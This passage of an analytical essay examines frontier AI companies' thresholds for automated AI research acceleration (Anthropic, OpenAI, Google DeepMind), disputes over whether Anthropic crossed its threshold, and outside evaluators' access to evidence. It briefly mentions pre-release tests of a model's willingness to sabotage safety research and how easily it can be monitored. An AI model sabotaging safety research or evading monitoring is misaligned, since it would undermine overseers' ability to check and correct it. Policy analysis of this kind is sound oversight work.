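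Better measurement would still help if both sides committed in advance to how they would interpret the results. Someone who expects an explosion could say how far human hours per improvement must fall before progress doubles, and a sceptic could name a pace that the tools explanation can't account for. Without such commitments, people could reinterpret the results of even a measure that met all four demands.

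### Anthropic's threshold

Company thresholds commit developers in advance to what they would treat as a warning. Cotra describes the threshold in the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in July 2026. To cross it, Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. AI's automation of research, rather than more computing power or other inputs, must also be a plausible cause.

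Sources disagree on whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. In its public report in August, the company put the speed-up below 2. According to Brinsa, METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative, given the figures in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. In early November, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Days later, Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that the company had already met it.

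These statements come from documents with different purposes. A company can be sued for leaving a known risk out of a securities filing, so it has a reason to warn investors early. A risk report explains why using the models was acceptable, which gives the company a reason to play down how close it is. METR (2026) had already found in May that the February report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

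Who is right depends on three parts of the wording, one of which is the baseline. If the earlier pace was 15 points a year on Anthropic's capabilities index, the threshold is 30, and dprkay's figure of 29 for recent models almost reaches it. If the company's normal pace was 19 points, the threshold is 38, which is 9 points above that figure.

The policy also uses the fastest sustained rate as its baseline, but Cotra's summary doesn't give a minimum length for the period. If the periods are short, random measurement error raises the baseline. For example, if the real pace was the same in three earlier periods and each measurement has a random error of 20 percent, the fastest of the three will on average look 17 percent faster than the real pace. Progress would then have to reach 2.3 times the real pace to meet the threshold. Longer periods reduce this error but may include months that were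 slow for other reasons.

A second difficulty is attributing the speed-up to AI. If METR's guess of 80 percent is right, AI alone has not quite doubled the pace. That would still satisfy Anthropic's wording, which requires only that AI be a plausible cause of the overall speed-up, though a strict reader could say the threshold has not been reached.

The last is measurement error. If the errors in METR's estimate of 1.9 are roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true figure is above 2 is about 40 percent, before accounting for doubts about the choice of models or benchmarks. More careful analysis of the same scores won't settle whether it is above 2. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* adds that "twice as fast" requires a scale with equal steps, which no existing measure of AI capability has.

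Cotra's reading seems more natural if March 2024 to October 2025 is a fair baseline, because the policy counts expected as well as observed progress and sets a low bar for attributing it to AI. If progress was unusually slow in that period, Anthropic's "imminently" is closer to right. The two readings are probably only months apart unless progress slows. The policy would be clearer if it named the baseline period in advance and stated what the company will do when the interval includes 2.

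### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it makes generational improvements possible in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and this pace lasts for several months. OpenAI's example of such an improvement is going from its reasoning model o1 to o3 in four weeks.

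The High level depends on an estimate of uplift, so it has the problems of every such estimate. OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined tasks under direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company hasn't explained how the intern's abilities compare with those of a mid-career engineer. If thousands of interns are available at once, they might help a team more than one engineer would.

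The speed test in the Critical level has a different weakness, which is that it confirms an explosion late. It requires a generation of progress every four weeks, a fifth of the 20 weeks it took in 2024. If the company waits four months to be sure the pace has lasted, it will have gone through about four generations, which would have taken more than a year and a half at the 2024 rate. Progress at twice or even four times the old pace would never trigger the test. The company also has to decide what counts as a generation. The other route to Critical, a superhuman research scientist, could give an earlier warning, but confirming it requires testing AI on whole research projects, which nobody has yet done on a large scale.

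Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as of September 2025, also has two levels. A model reaches the first when people have used it to accelerate AI development and AI progress has become substantially faster than in the past. The February 2025 version gave twice the 2020–2024 pace as an example. A model reaches the second when it can fully automate the work of any team at Google that improves AI, at about the same total cost.

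Of these, only the second level compares the full cost of AI with the full cost of people, so it is a good test of whether a company would want to replace researchers. But a developer in a race might pay three times as much for research that finishes in a tenth of the time, and an AI at that price would not meet the threshold.

The table shows how the thresholds would probably respond to different situations, based on their wording.

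| Situation | Anthropic | OpenAI (Critical) | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress doubles, mostly because of AI | Yes | No | Probably |
| Progress doubles because of more chips | No | No | No |
| Progress is five times as fast for several months because of AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI replaces a research team at equal cost, but progress doesn't speed up | No | Only if it is a superhuman research scientist | Yes |
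| AI speeds up chemistry but not AI research | No | No | No |

Anthropic's threshold would give the earliest warning of acceleration, but people would dispute the baseline and the cause. Google DeepMind's automation level could detect that AI is replacing researchers before any acceleration begins. None of the thresholds requires gains to spread beyond AI research, so a company could cross all of them without a classical singularity. They warn of one part of the claim, and developers chose them to manage risk rather than to answer the wider question.

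### Who can see the evidence

Someone must also be able to check whether a threshold has been crossed. The AI companies have the scores of unreleased models, the dates staff got access to them, and records of computing power. Outside evaluators see some of this under agreements that differ by company.

METR had the right to say when Anthropic removed something and whether METR's findings depended on the removed material. The separate evaluation of Mythos 5.2 was also unpaid. For that one, METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text.

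OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol's unedited reasoning and to a version of the model that METR calls "railfree", and shared reports of incidents inside the company. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the publication. Both sides understood this review as a check for confidential information, and METR did not change its conclusions because of it. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warns readers not to treat the arrangement as formal oversight.

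The AI Security Institute also tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and could read the model's full reasoning. OpenAI's summary of the tests covers the model's hacking skills, its willingness to sabotage safety research and how easily people can monitor it. The tests don't measure how quickly OpenAI is improving its models.

People outside the AI companies depend on what the companies choose to publish. In November, OpenAI released figures on agent use, lines of code, experiments and the cost of agents relative to staff, along with its own version of the capabilities index. Anthropic also reports progress on its own scale, the AECI. Readers can compare the two companies on these scales only if both scales include some of the same models and benchmarks.

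Mowshowitz supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence. A subpoena could let officials check whether the company has crossed its threshold, and they wouldn't have to publish the details that Anthropic fears would help its competitors. But it would provide only a single snapshot. To follow a trend, an outside body would need the same figures from every leading developer at regular intervals, including the scores of internal models, the baseline for each comparison, the computing power used for research and the hours people worked.
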